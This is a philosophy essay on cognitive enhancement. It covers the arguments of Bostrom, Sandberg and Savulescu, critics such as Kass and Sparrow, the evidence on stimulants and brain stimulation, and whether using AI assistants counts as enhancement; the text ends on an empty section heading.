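# Transhumanist Philosophers on Cognitive Enhancement and AI: Bostrom, Sandberg and Savulescu

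## Bostrom's defence of enhancement as a free choice

Cognitive enhancement means improving core mental capacities, such as memory or attention, rather than repairing a specific defect. It can work through internal changes, such as a drug or a genetic change, or through external tools, such as a computer. Whether people should seek it became a prominent question in applied ethics in the early 2000s, and three Oxford philosophers gave the best-known arguments in favour. Nick Bostrom directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, where Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, worked with him. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who first trained in medicine, is known mainly for Procreative Beneficence, the principle that parents should select the child expected to have the best life from among the children they could have.

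Transhumanists believe that technology can improve human nature and that people should be free to use it on themselves. Bioconservatives believe that nobody should use technology to modify human nature. The two camps disagree most about posthumans. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defined a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, of health, cognition or emotion, that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Someone still vigorous at 170 would count, even if they were born an ordinary human.

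The clause about repairing a defect raises a difficulty. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008) imagine a woman whose natural ability is two standard deviations above average, but who has a neurological disease that lowers it by one. She is ill but still cleverer than most people, and curing her is therapy even though it raises her further above them. Someone who starts two standard deviations below average and gains one has received an enhancement but remains below average. Bostrom and Roache conclude that the line between therapy and enhancement is a problem only for those who think it matters morally. Kass (2003), the leading bioconservative writer, partly agrees. In the essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, he called the distinction inadequate for moral analysis and preferred to ask what makes a use of biotechnology good or bad.

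### Four senses of "necessary"

Calling enhancement necessary may mean that the law requires it, that competition forces people into it, that someone morally owes it, or that humanity as a whole needs it. A philosopher can accept any of these claims and reject the rest, as the example of literacy shows. A law may require children to attend school. Where no law requires it, competition for work may still leave an adult who cannot read with little choice but to learn. A parent may owe a child the chance to learn, whether or not anyone enforces that duty. A country may need enough readers to run its courts and hospitals, even if no particular citizen has a duty to be one of them.

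Opponents of enhancement noticed early that people might not remain free to refuse it. Kass warned that what is permitted and widely used "may become mandatory", since parents who refused memory drugs for their children might look neglectful if most children took them. Bostrom and Sandberg took up competitive pressure in 2009, but in 2005 Bostrom was arguing for the more basic claim that people should be allowed to enhance themselves at all.

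### Two fears about posthumans

Bostrom wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) against bioconservatives who wanted broad and even global bans on enhancement. He defends morphological freedom, which lets people decide which enhancements to apply to their own bodies and minds, and reproductive freedom, which lets parents decide which reproductive technologies to use. He then examines two fears about where these freedoms might lead.

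One objection to enhancement is that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who did it. Kass, who then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. He concluded that people need a particular respect for their own given nature. Bostrom replies that what is natural is no guide to what is good, because nature produces cancer, malaria and dementia, and human nature includes dispositions to murder, torture and racism.

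This reply weakens Kass's position less than it seems to, because Kass makes the same point in the essay Bostrom quotes. The philosopher Michael Sandel had urged people to appreciate the "giftedness" of life, and Kass responds that smallpox and Alzheimer's disease are gifts too, so gratitude is no guide to which gifts to refuse. Kass argues that what is given deserves protection only where it is also good, and his candidates include natural procreation, the human life cycle and finitude itself. The dispute is over whether those things are good, which a list of diseases does not settle.

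Bostrom has a stronger reply to a prediction Kass made elsewhere, that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably produce the contented, stunted society of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He argues that the forecast lacks support and that the outcome is not inevitable. Huxley's citizens are also not posthuman, because their rulers have engineered most of them to be less intelligent and trained them not to want independence. Bostrom thinks the best protection against such rulers is to defend individual choice about enhancement.

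The other fear is violence between posthumans and ordinary humans. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty that would require states to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. They reasoned that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would produce a new species. These posthumans, they argued, would probably see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might foresee this and attack first. They therefore described the unaccountable genetic engineer as a potential bioterrorist.

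Bostrom answers that one group may always decide that another is fit for slaughter, but modern societies have built laws and institutions to stop it. These do not depend on equal ability, since they already protect people of very different strength and intelligence from one another. For example, the tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they do not. Bostrom also doubts that enhancement would split humanity in two. He thinks a continuum is much more likely, with people modified in different ways and degrees and overlapping with the unmodified. He grants that inequality and discrimination could still become serious and would call for social remedies.

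The example of height is limited, because being tall does not enable anyone to overthrow a state. Bostrom recognises this and considers beings so capable that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He writes that the prospect of superintelligent machines, which would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, could raise this concern, perhaps in a few decades. In his view, whoever creates such a being would have an obligation to ensure that it has humane inclinations, and an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. He then sets the scenario aside as science fiction, distinct from the immediate task of improving human capacities step by step. He discusses the duties of the machines' makers here, but does not suggest that people should enhance themselves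 to keep up.

### Dignity as status and as excellence

Bioconservatives often object that enhancement threatens human dignity. Bostrom thinks people sometimes use the word "dignity" in place of clear ideas, and he distinguishes two senses of it. Dignity as moral status is the inalienable right to a basic level of respect. Dignity as excellence is worthiness or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He holds that posthumans could have both.

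The political scientist Francis Fukuyama ties moral status to the species. He argues that every human has an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, and that it is dangerous to deny that this quality raises humans above the rest of nature. Bostrom understands the worry to be that more capable newcomers would lower the moral status of others, whether infants, disabled people or everyone unenhanced. He replies that Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without lowering anyone else's. One can fairly object that those groups were not superior in ability to the people who admitted them, so the precedent is little evidence of how superior newcomers would behave.

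*Transhumanism, Human Dignity, and Moral Status* contains a better argument for posthumans' own moral status. In it, Sandler and Basl consider what gives anyone that status. Species membership looks as arbitrary as race, since a being like us in every respect except its species should have the same status. More promising grounds are psychological capacities, such as autonomy and empathy, and relationships of care or cooperation. A better memory removes none of these. Sandler and Basl allow that some enhancements might destroy the relevant capacities, so the answer depends on the particular change. Their reasoning also counts against Annas and colleagues, who treat species membership as central to human rights. But it leaves open whether status rises with capacity, in which case posthumans could claim more of it than anyone else. For humans and posthumans to be equal, there must be a threshold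 above which extra capacity gives no extra status.

Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans should lack dignity as excellence, and thinks they may even reach higher levels of moral excellence than any human. Bostrom (2008) later developed this idea in *Dignity and Enhancement*, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who saw dignity in composure, restraint and a quiet firmness before the world. Better self-control would add to this kind of dignity, while greatly heightened empathy might disturb it. Bostrom argues that calm produced by a pill can still be a person's own, especially if she chose to take it and the choice expresses her deepest wishes.

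Rubin (2009), in *Commentary on Bostrom*, uses Kolnai's ideas to argue against Bostrom. Kolnai puts most weight on the ability to endure what one gets without necessarily coming to like it. Dignity arises in how people come to terms with things they did not choose. Bostrom's 2008 essay ends by imagining a world whose inhabitants can remake themselves and their surroundings at will, and he expects them to restrain themselves out of "quiet values". Rubin asks why they would. Kings and conquerors who showed mercy were moved by religious obligation, social hierarchy or the prudent thought that fortunes change. Without any outside limits, those reasons would disappear too. He cites George Orwell's remark that people in a fully mechanised society, where nobody needs to be strong, would more likely grow fat than godlike.

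The best answer is to concede the point about unlimited power but deny that enhancement as such confers it. A woman with a better memory and thirty more healthy years still has to live with other people's wills, with bereavement and with problems she cannot solve. Medicine has already removed many natural necessities, for which Kass himself says he is grateful, and few would conclude that cured patients lost their chance of dignity. As Bostrom points out, dignity in Kolnai's sense is also one virtue among several, and a person who lost some of it might gain in others. Rubin's criticism does not affect moral status either. It does have force against the far end of Bostrom's vision, where control over oneself becomes nearly complete. Rubin asks for a reason to expect the hopeful outcome that Bostrom presents there as a possibility.

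### Children, choice and duty

Children cannot consent to enhancement as adults can, and Bostrom considers two German philosophers who thought this made parental choice a kind of tyranny. One of them, Hans Jonas, feared the power of the living over defenceless descendants. Bostrom replies that the descendants would have better technology than their ancestors, so they could make themselves less intelligent or less healthy if they wished. He adds that the alternative to parents' choice is blind chance, which harms children in ways that would send a parent to prison. The reply about technology works better for future generations than for a particular child, who has to grow up with the alteration before she can undo it.

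Jürgen Habermas worried that if people knew someone had programmed their heredity, that knowledge alone could narrow their sense of choice and upset the symmetry between free and equal people. Bostrom has a strong answer to the worry about choice. He argues that a woman whose parents selected her genes is as free as she would be if chance had determined them, and freer if the selection gave her wider talents or greater self-control. He adds that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. He does not reply separately to the worry about symmetry, although a designer and the person designed have an unusual relationship even when the design is good.

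Bostrom does not argue that anyone must enhance. Because people will differ profoundly over these technologies, he considers it crucial that "no one solution be imposed on everyone from above". He cites the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, which both left and right had once favoured, as a warning against letting governments curtail reproductive freedom. In his view, those who want others to choose wisely should use information, public debate and education. He allows the state to intervene when someone abuses these freedoms to harm another person, and to protect a future child from genuinely harmful genetic interventions. His principle rules out compulsory enhancement as firmly as a general ban, so in 2005 he rejects necessity in the legal sense.

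Bostrom does, however, describe a limited moral duty to enhance. In answering Habermas, he calls it "irresponsible", once a safe and effective alternative exists, to gamble on a child's being born with "congenitally diminished basic capacities" or a raised susceptibility to disease. This duty falls on parents, depends on safety, and concerns diminished capacities rather than average ones. The last limit is not very secure, since Bostrom and Roache later wrote that any line between low and normal ability is arbitrary. If the line has no moral weight, it is hard to see why a parent's responsibility should stop there, and Savulescu had already argued, with Procreative Beneficence, that it does not.

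### The Reversal Test

Bostrom ends the 2005 paper by accusing bioconservatives of a double standard. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, he argues, nobody would call for a ban because a child might suffer on discovering that her parents had "programmed" her talent. Yet critics treat a very similar objection as serious when the enhancement is genetic.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord turned this charge into a procedure in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspect that much opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Part of their evidence is a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had and 5.7 per cent preferred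 the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was getting. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their existing service and only 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable service of the first group.

The test applies, for example, to a critic who thinks that a safe and affordable treatment to raise everyone's intelligence a little would have bad results overall, perhaps because people would grow bored faster or invent worse weapons. The critic will almost certainly also reject an equally safe treatment that lowers everyone's intelligence a little. If V(x) is the goodness of the consequences when average intelligence is x, and m is its present level, the critic holds that V(m + d) < V(m) and V(m − d) < V(m) for a small change d, which makes m a local optimum. Since few points on such a curve are local optima, it would be a striking coincidence if human intelligence were at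 one. The critic needs to explain why it is, and should suspect bias if they can't. Annas and colleagues wanted a ban in order to put the burden of proof on those who would alter humans, whereas Bostrom and Ord put it on those who would leave intelligence where it is.

They grant that someone may be able to meet this burden. Evolution has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size near its best value. It is much less likely to have done so for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, people now have enough food to support a large brain, and evolution selects for reproduction rather than well-being. Transition costs might also justify keeping things as they are, as they might for Americans reluctant to adopt the metric system. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new doorways and clothes for no obvious gain. They argue that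 raising intelligence would incur such costs only once, while the benefits would last.

A second thought experiment, which they call the Double Reversal Test, accounts for both transition costs and risk. A poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. People take a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison begins to clear, and intelligence is about to rise above its original level. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Letting intelligence rise produces a result equivalent to giving the therapy to a healthy population at the start, so anyone who accepts both judgements has a strong reason to think that enhancing the healthy population would also have been good.

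As an argument about consequences, the test is hard to resist, at least for modest changes, but it doesn't rule out objections of other kinds. Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel's view may pass the test outright, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. They also admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It therefore gives much stronger support for a somewhat cleverer population than for a posthuman one.

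A good outcome does not by itself oblige anyone to bring it about. But when Bostrom and Ord reply to the worry that enhancement is risky, they go beyond free choice and consider what humanity as a whole needs. They suggest that greater intelligence could help people cope with pandemics and foresee threats to civilisation that nobody yet understands, and that reducing such risks "might turn out to be a strong reason" for developing enhancement as soon as possible.

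## Bostrom and Sandberg on enhancement that is hard to refuse

Bostrom's 2005 defence of free choice would protect people from a government that bans or imposes enhancement, but not from the effects of other people's choices. Someone legally free to refuse a memory drug may still lose a job to an applicant who takes it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) took up this problem in *Cognitive Enhancement*, a survey of enhancement methods, the ethical objections to them and the rules that govern them.

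### A definition that includes schools and software

Bostrom and Sandberg define cognitive enhancement broadly enough to cover both internal and external methods. Internal methods include education, exercise, caffeine, prescription stimulants, magnetic stimulation of the brain, genetic changes and implants. External methods range from pen and paper to wearable computers and search engines. The definition also covers networks that let many people think together, such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

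Bostrom and Sandberg's broad definition of enhancement supports their argument about regulation. If a school and a pill can both improve memory, anyone who wants stricter rules for the pill needs a reason. Safety is the obvious one, but they reply that education has risks too, since it can produce fanatics and skilled rationalisers, and it is given to children too young to consent. The broad definition also makes it easy to claim too much, because the success of schools and the internet is weak evidence for implants. Each method has to be judged on its own results.

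In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg estimated that biomedical methods typically improved performance on test tasks by about 10–20%. Training in memory techniques could improve performance by 1,000% or more, but only on narrow tasks such as memorising sequences of numbers. Computing had produced the most dramatic advances in people's ability to process information. They noticed that drugs gave small gains across many tasks, while software and memory techniques gave large gains on a few. They also thought that people could leave storing and retrieving data to computers, but could not yet rely on them as much for the knowledge and strategies that turn data into skilled thinking.

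Recent reviews of drugs in healthy people report small effects, measured in standard deviations, which cannot be compared directly with the 2009 percentages. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials of a single dose of modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, in adults who were not short of sleep. The average benefit was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, examined modafinil and two other stimulants and found benefits only in certain areas of cognition.

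Brain stimulation has done little better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, combined 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did cognitive training while receiving either a weak electric current through the scalp or a sham treatment. The current improved working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, by 0.19 standard deviations. An enhancement of a core capacity should improve performance both on the tasks people practised and on other tests of working memory. The benefit was statistically significant only on the practised tasks, although the difference between the two results was not itself significant.

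Laboratory gains may also fail to help with ordinary work. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 healthy students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. Some received only a placebo, while others received 20 mg of the stimulant either before studying or before the exam. The average grade out of ten was 6.4 with placebo alone, 6.6 with the drug before studying and 7.0 with the drug before the exam, but the differences were not significant. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. According to surveys cited by Sambeth and colleagues, 10–20% of students nevertheless use drugs to improve their exam results. Believing that the drugs work can be enough to create competitive pressure, since a student who thinks they help her rivals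 has a reason to take them too.

### Arms races and wider benefits

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others not having it. Roache (2008), in *Enhancement and Cheating*, quotes the economist Fred Hirsch on why it is wasteful for everyone to pursue such goods: "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better".

The waste arises, for example, when two equally able candidates compete for a job worth V, and a drug guarantees the job to either of them who takes it alone. Taking the drug reduces a candidate's payoff by c, counting money, effort and side effects. The candidates have even chances if neither takes it or if both do, so each can expect V/2 in the first case and V/2 − c in the second. Yet whenever c is less than V/2, each does better by taking the drug, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up worse off by c than if neither had.

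Bostrom and Sandberg agree that a purely positional enhancement would lead to an arms race with no net gain. But they argue that most cognitive abilities are not purely positional. A good memory is worth having even if everyone else has one, and cleverer people may solve problems that affect everybody. Suppose the drug also brings a direct benefit b to the person who takes it and a benefit s to the other candidate. If both take it, each can expect V/2 − c + b + s, which is more than V/2 whenever b + s exceeds c.

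Some of their evidence for these wider benefits is weak. They cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women, but part of that rise may come from beating other people to well-paid jobs. They also cite economic models of the harm that lead in drinking water does by lowering intelligence, but one of the studies behind this example also estimates lost earnings. Roache's example of cancer research is more convincing. If enhanced scientists found a cure sooner, millions of people would benefit, whether or not the scientists had gained an advantage over their colleagues.

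Benefits of this kind make enhancement harder to refuse. A candidate who refuses the drug while her rival takes it receives only s, and so gives up V/2 + b − c, a loss that grows with the direct benefit b. The reply to the arms race therefore gives good reason to think that widespread enhancement could leave people better off, but no reason to think that they would remain free to decline it.

Bostrom and Sandberg concede that an enhancement may be "entirely voluntary and yet become difficult to avoid". They report a suggestion that many people would prefer an airline or hospital whose staff take drugs to stay alert. At first this preference would create opportunities for workers willing to take the drugs, but competition might eventually close some jobs to everyone else.

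The case for the drugs is stronger for tired pilots and doctors than for rested students. In studies that Bostrom and Sandberg cite, modafinil improved attention and working memory in sleep-deprived doctors and pilots. Bostrom and Sandberg also report that naps maintained performance better than modafinil or amphetamine over 48 hours of sleep deprivation, although the drugs did better over 24 hours. An airline could often solve the problem of tired pilots by changing its rosters, and if it relies on pills instead, its staff take an avoidable medical risk.

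### The comparison with literacy

Bostrom and Sandberg compare this pressure with the pressure to read, which comes from both compulsory schooling and the disadvantages of illiteracy. Hardly anyone objects to compulsory literacy, even though learning to read changes how the brain processes language. A person who deliberately avoids education is left to face the consequences. They suggest that social support for people who refuse other enhancements may shrink as these become accepted and affordable.

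Bostrom and Sandberg present this as a prediction. They call it "possible" and do not argue that people who refuse would deserve less help or that anyone has a duty to enhance, although they mention Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence. But the comparison is very favourable, and none of their policy proposals would protect a worker who refuses. They also call for a "culture of enhancement" with norms to support it, which would probably increase the pressure. They accept that competition could make enhancement necessary, and they seem fairly untroubled by it.

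The comparison with reading holds only to the extent that an enhancement resembles reading. Reading is safe, the state teaches it for free, and people who have learned it do not have to keep buying it. It also becomes more useful as more people learn, because there is more to read and more people to write to. A stimulant has few of these advantages. Methylphenidate can raise blood pressure and carries a risk of abuse, a worker would have to keep taking it, and one pilot's pill does not make another's more effective. The fact that reading also changes the brain is a good answer to someone who thinks that altering the brain is always wrong, but it does not answer a pilot who objects to risking her health to keep her job.

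The comparison with literacy also gives little support to cutting help for people who go without enhancement. Most adults who cannot read did not choose illiteracy, and many governments pay for classes to help them. Similarly, some people will avoid a stimulant because of a heart condition. An employer who penalised everyone not taking the drug would treat these people as though they had simply refused it.

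### Rights, risk and public money

The policy proposals in the 2009 paper are mainly about access. Bostrom and Sandberg find a very strong case for a negative right to enhancement, under which nobody may prevent people from improving their own minds. They are less sure about a positive right, which would oblige the state to provide enhancements, but they suggest the social benefits may prove large enough to justify subsidies for the poor, as with education.

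They also want large-scale public funding for research and a new approach to drug approval. Regulators license medicines to treat disease, so a company struggles to win approval for a drug that only improves healthy people. Anyone who might benefit then needs a diagnosis or a sympathetic doctor to get the drug, which favours the well informed and well connected.

To manage risk, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest permitting any enhancement that is no more dangerous than smoking, mountain climbing or horse riding. Another option is to license people to use a riskier enhancement if they can show that they understand it and can handle it responsibly. They acknowledge that a demanding test might exclude people of low cognitive ability, who could have the most to gain.

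The proposed risk limit is hard to reconcile with their account of competition. Societies let people climb mountains partly because climbers choose the danger freely, and very few people would lose their livelihood by not climbing. If competition forces workers to take a drug, their consent is a weaker justification for the risk. Regulators would then have good reason to set a stricter limit for drugs that employers are likely to favour.

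Some cheaper measures avoid this difficulty. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, make many of the same proposals but add treating iodine deficiency, which then affected about two billion people. Deficient populations scored 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points lower on average than others, and iodised salt cost about five US cents per person per year. Correcting a deficiency is closer to therapy than to what most people understand as enhancement, but the possible gain is several times larger than any reported in the reviews of modafinil and brain stimulation in healthy adults.

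### Sparrow's "enhanced rat race"

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is not satisfied by the claim that enhancement brings real benefits as well as positional ones. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones and cameras. Many would be hard to update. Parents can alter an embryo only once, some implants may work only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, and scar tissue from surgery can prevent a later upgrade. Each cohort would enter adulthood with better abilities than the one before, but the next would soon surpass it. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near their peak relative to others. Sparrow thinks this period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

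He calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People would compete frantically during their brief advantage, then spend decades watching younger rivals take the best positions. Many would regret that they, or their parents, had not waited for a better version. Longer lives would make this worse by adding years of obsolescence. An old enhancement might even leave someone worse off than if she had never had one. For example, she might never learn to read because an implant connects her to the internet, and then find that the manufacturer has gone out of business.

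These harms can occur even if nobody wants to beat others. A woman may enhance her memory for its own sake and still lose her position to people with newer enhancements. Sparrow therefore describes a collective action problem, in which each person may rationally accept an available enhancement while also rationally preferring that nobody could have it. He thinks a society may be justified in prohibiting an enhancement if the disadvantages of falling behind outweigh its direct benefits.

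The best reply is that the argument applies only where enhancements improve rapidly and people cannot replace the ones they have, conditions Sparrow himself states. If major improvements took decades, people would have long careers before younger rivals overtook them, much as they do now. If they could switch to a newer drug, they would not be stuck with the old one. Today's stimulants and scalp electrodes are easy to stop or replace, and there is no sign of rapid progress in the trials. Altering an embryo is permanent, but it would cause a rat race only if the techniques improved quickly.

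People with old enhancements might also share in the wealth that younger people create. Sparrow doubts that this would be enough, because recent technological progress has benefited people unevenly and people care about their rank as well as their income. These doubts are reasonable, but redistribution, along with implants that surgeons can safely replace, would be worth trying before a ban that deprived everyone of the direct benefits of enhancement. Sparrow does not call for a ban on any particular enhancement, and he recommends designing implants that people can update.

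### Is using AI cognitive enhancement?

AI assistants improve very quickly, but users can switch to a newer one whenever they can afford it, so these assistants meet only one of Sparrow's two conditions. Whether using them counts as cognitive enhancement depends on the definition.

The 2009 definition includes external systems, so an AI assistant counts as an enhancement if it extends a core capacity such as memory or reasoning. Bostrom and Sandberg already included "remembrance agents", programs that searched a user's files and email for documents relevant to what she was doing. Today's assistants can also draft a reply, check its argument and translate it. They produce large gains across a wide range of tasks, a combination Bostrom and Sandberg had not found in any single method.

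Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, draw a distinction that the 2009 definition leaves out. They reserve "enhancement" in the full sense for something that alters a person's own functioning. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making her better at arithmetic. They propose the term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. Most current uses of AI would be augmentation, and only some would be enhancement.

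One way to close the gap is the extended mind thesis, which holds that an external object can become part of someone's mind. Erler and Müller discuss the philosopher Andy Clark's version, in which the object must be reliably available, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically. Someone who always carries an AI adviser and always trusts it might then be reasoning with it as she does with her own brain. Erler and Müller point out that the thesis is controversial.

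The thesis also fits AI assistants awkwardly. They make mistakes, so a sensible user checks their output, and the more carefully she checks, the less she meets the condition of automatic acceptance. The thesis doesn't suit a system that completes a whole task by itself either. A manager whose AI system writes a report overnight has delegated the work, much as she might have given it to a colleague.

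A more useful question is what a person can do after she closes the assistant. A student who has it question her about a proof until she can explain every step has improved her own reasoning. If she asks for the finished proof and hands it in, she may have learned nothing. The broad definition obscures this difference because she produces better work in both cases. Erler and Müller take seriously the worry that people who let a machine reason for them will lose the ability through lack of practice, and suggest that some AI advisers could instead prompt users to think for themselves.

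An employer who pays for finished work may care little about the difference either. Competition can therefore push people towards AI whether or not it counts as enhancement, and some employers already demand it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that he expected all of them to use AI routinely and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, had not set up AI coding tools by his deadline. These demands closely match the 2009 prediction about jobs closed to the unenhanced, except that the workers have to use software rather than alter their brains. Two technology companies are, however, a poor guide to employers in general.

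This kind of pressure is easier to defend than pressure to take a drug. Erler and Müller think that forcing staff to accept a brain implant could violate their right to bodily integrity. They are less sure that requiring a removable device, such as a headset that monitors attention, is wrong in itself, and they compare it to compulsory training. An ordinary AI assistant is less intrusive than the headset because it does not measure brain activity. It also resembles literacy more closely than a pill does, since it helps with many kinds of work and carries no direct medical risk. But learning to read gives people an ability of their own, whereas a worker who has to let an assistant draft everything may gradually lose the ability to write without it. She would then find the assistant hard to give up even if none of her rivals used one.

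## Savulescu on enhancement as a moral duty

Savulescu argues that enhancement is a moral duty, above all for parents. In 2001 he set out the parents' duty as the principle of Procreative Beneficence, under which they should choose, from the children they could have, one whose life is expected to be at least as good as any of the others'.

### Choosing between two embryos

Savulescu's simplest case is a couple who have two embryos from fertility treatment and can implant one. The only problem tests find is that one embryo has a genetic predisposition to asthma. Nothing else favours that embryo, so the couple have a reason to implant the other. Savulescu applies the same reasoning to genes unconnected with disease, including genes for intelligence. Asthma matters because it makes life worse, and other traits can do that too. He would allow couples to select for such traits even if this maintained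 or increased social inequality.

The couple would not harm a child with asthma by having her, because she would never have existed if they had implanted the other embryo, and a life with asthma is well worth living. If they did anything wrong, it was to pass over a better life they could have started. The duty is unusual because no particular person can complain when parents neglect it.

Savulescu later restated the principle with the philosopher Guy Kahane in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009). They argue that when would-be parents can choose between possible children, there is "a significant moral reason" for them to prefer whichever one is likely to have the most well-being. They add that the principle does not favour what is normal. On their account, a trait is a disability if it tends to make life worse for a particular person in a particular setting,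 however common or rare the trait is.

Robert Sparrow, who warned of the enhanced rat race, rejects the principle. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), he accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. A person may have a reason to give money to each of a hundred charities without being obliged to give to any particular one. Similarly, parents may have some reason to want the best for their children without being obliged to produce the best child possible. The charge is fair, since Savulescu elsewhere defends "a moral obligation or moral reason" to enhance as if the two were interchangeable. The 2009 wording is more careful, although the paper's title still includes the word "obligation". It gives couples a reason that other considerations can outweigh, which does not establish what they must do.

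Sparrow also thinks the principle has more in common with the old eugenics than Savulescu admits. Savulescu replies that the eugenics movement relied on shoddy science and coercion to impose a state's vision of a healthy population, whereas today's couples choose freely and for the good of the child. This answers the comparison with state programmes but not Sparrow's point that the principle would make parents complicit in racism and homophobia. In a racist society, a child with darker skin may face a harder life, so the principle gives parents a reason to select a lighter-skinned child even if no official tells them to. Savulescu and Kahane could say that the reason not to give in to prejudice outweighs this one. If so, parents need another moral principle to decide when to set Procreative Beneficence aside.

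### From treating disease to improving lives

In *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, Savulescu goes beyond embryo selection. He argues that people should enhance themselves and their existing children, and that this is the same kind of obligation as treating and preventing disease.

Savulescu imagines two families. The Neglectful Parents have a child with a stunning intellect who needs a cheap dietary supplement to keep it. They fail to provide it, and his intellect becomes normal. The Lazy Parents have a child of normal intellect whom the same supplement would make just as brilliant, but they can't be bothered to provide it. Savulescu concludes that both couples act equally wrongly, because in each family a child who could have been brilliant is ordinary. He then extends the argument to other biological interventions, and argues that parents who withhold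 them also wrong their children unless these interventions differ from the supplement in some relevant way.

One possible difference is that the first child loses an ability and the second only fails to gain one. This seems to matter little when the children are too young to have built their lives around their abilities, and Bostrom and Ord would suspect status quo bias. Cost and risk matter more. The supplement is cheap, safe and certain to work, so a parent has no excuse for withholding it. Iodised salt comes close to meeting those conditions, but a cautious parent could reasonably refuse genetic changes to an embryo.

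The duty also needs a limit. Savulescu writes that parents who fail to improve a child's physical, musical or psychological capacities wrong the child, just as they would by giving her a poison that stunted those capacities. Taken literally, this means that almost every parent has wronged their child, since almost any child could have had more music lessons. The claim is much more plausible when the benefit to the child is large and the burden on the parents is small. Sandel objects that enhancement would bring an "explosion" of such responsibilities, but Gordon (2024) argues in *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion* that the objection fails.

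Savulescu answers people who accept good schools but not genetic changes much as Bostrom and Sandberg do, by arguing that upbringing alters biology too. He cites rats that received extensive care from their mothers and showed chemical changes to their DNA, which passed to the next generation. Upbringing can also have irreversible effects, as when neglect scars a child for life. Like the comparison with reading, these examples don't show whether any particular change is safe.

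His argument from disease is more important. *New breeds of humans* (2005) argues that anyone committed to treating and preventing disease is also committed to enhancement, so far as it promotes well-being, because health is valuable as a means to a good life. Few people think mountain climbers are irrational for risking their health to achieve something. If doctors should treat disease because it stops people from living well, then other traits that do the same deserve attention too.

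A duty to enhance requires some idea of a good life, and critics may doubt that anyone can rank lives. Savulescu considers three theories, on which a good life consists in happiness, in satisfied desires, or in objectively worthwhile activities such as gaining knowledge and forming deep relationships. He points out that illness is bad on all three, and he thinks some traits are useful in almost any life, such as memory, intelligence, self-discipline, patience and empathy. This is a reasonable answer when one embryo or treatment is better in a single respect, but it gives parents little help in choosing between a better memory and a more cheerful temperament.

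Savulescu's evidence that such traits improve lives is uneven. He relies on an experiment in which four-year-olds could eat one marshmallow right away or wait and get two. Ten years later, those who had been better at waiting had more friends and did better academically. But they may have come from calmer or richer homes, so the experiment does not show that a drug or a gene for self-control would have the same effect.

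The duty to treat disease may be stronger than the duty to enhance, even if well-being is the reason for both. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. On that view, a health service with a limited budget should relieve a sick child's pain before it makes a healthy child cleverer. Savulescu could accept this and still claim that the two obligations are of the same kind, but enhancement would be much less urgent than the comparison with disease suggests.

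### A duty the state may not enforce

Savulescu does not want the law to enforce any of this. Others may inform, advise and try to persuade parents, but not coerce them. He bases this partly on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that people discover which lives are good through "experiments in living". Savulescu argues that "experiments in reproduction" are just as important, because couples need freedom to act on their own judgement of which lives have good prospects. Couples still ought to have the child with the best prospects, but they largely decide for themselves what those are.

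Savulescu considers an enhancement permissible only if it is reasonably safe, does not harm others, and is distributed justly. When parents choose for a child, they must also act on a plausible view of what is good for her and leave her able to choose among a reasonable range of lives. If a change can wait until she is old enough to decide, they should leave it to her. He therefore permits fewer enhancements for children than for adults.

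### A definition based on well-being

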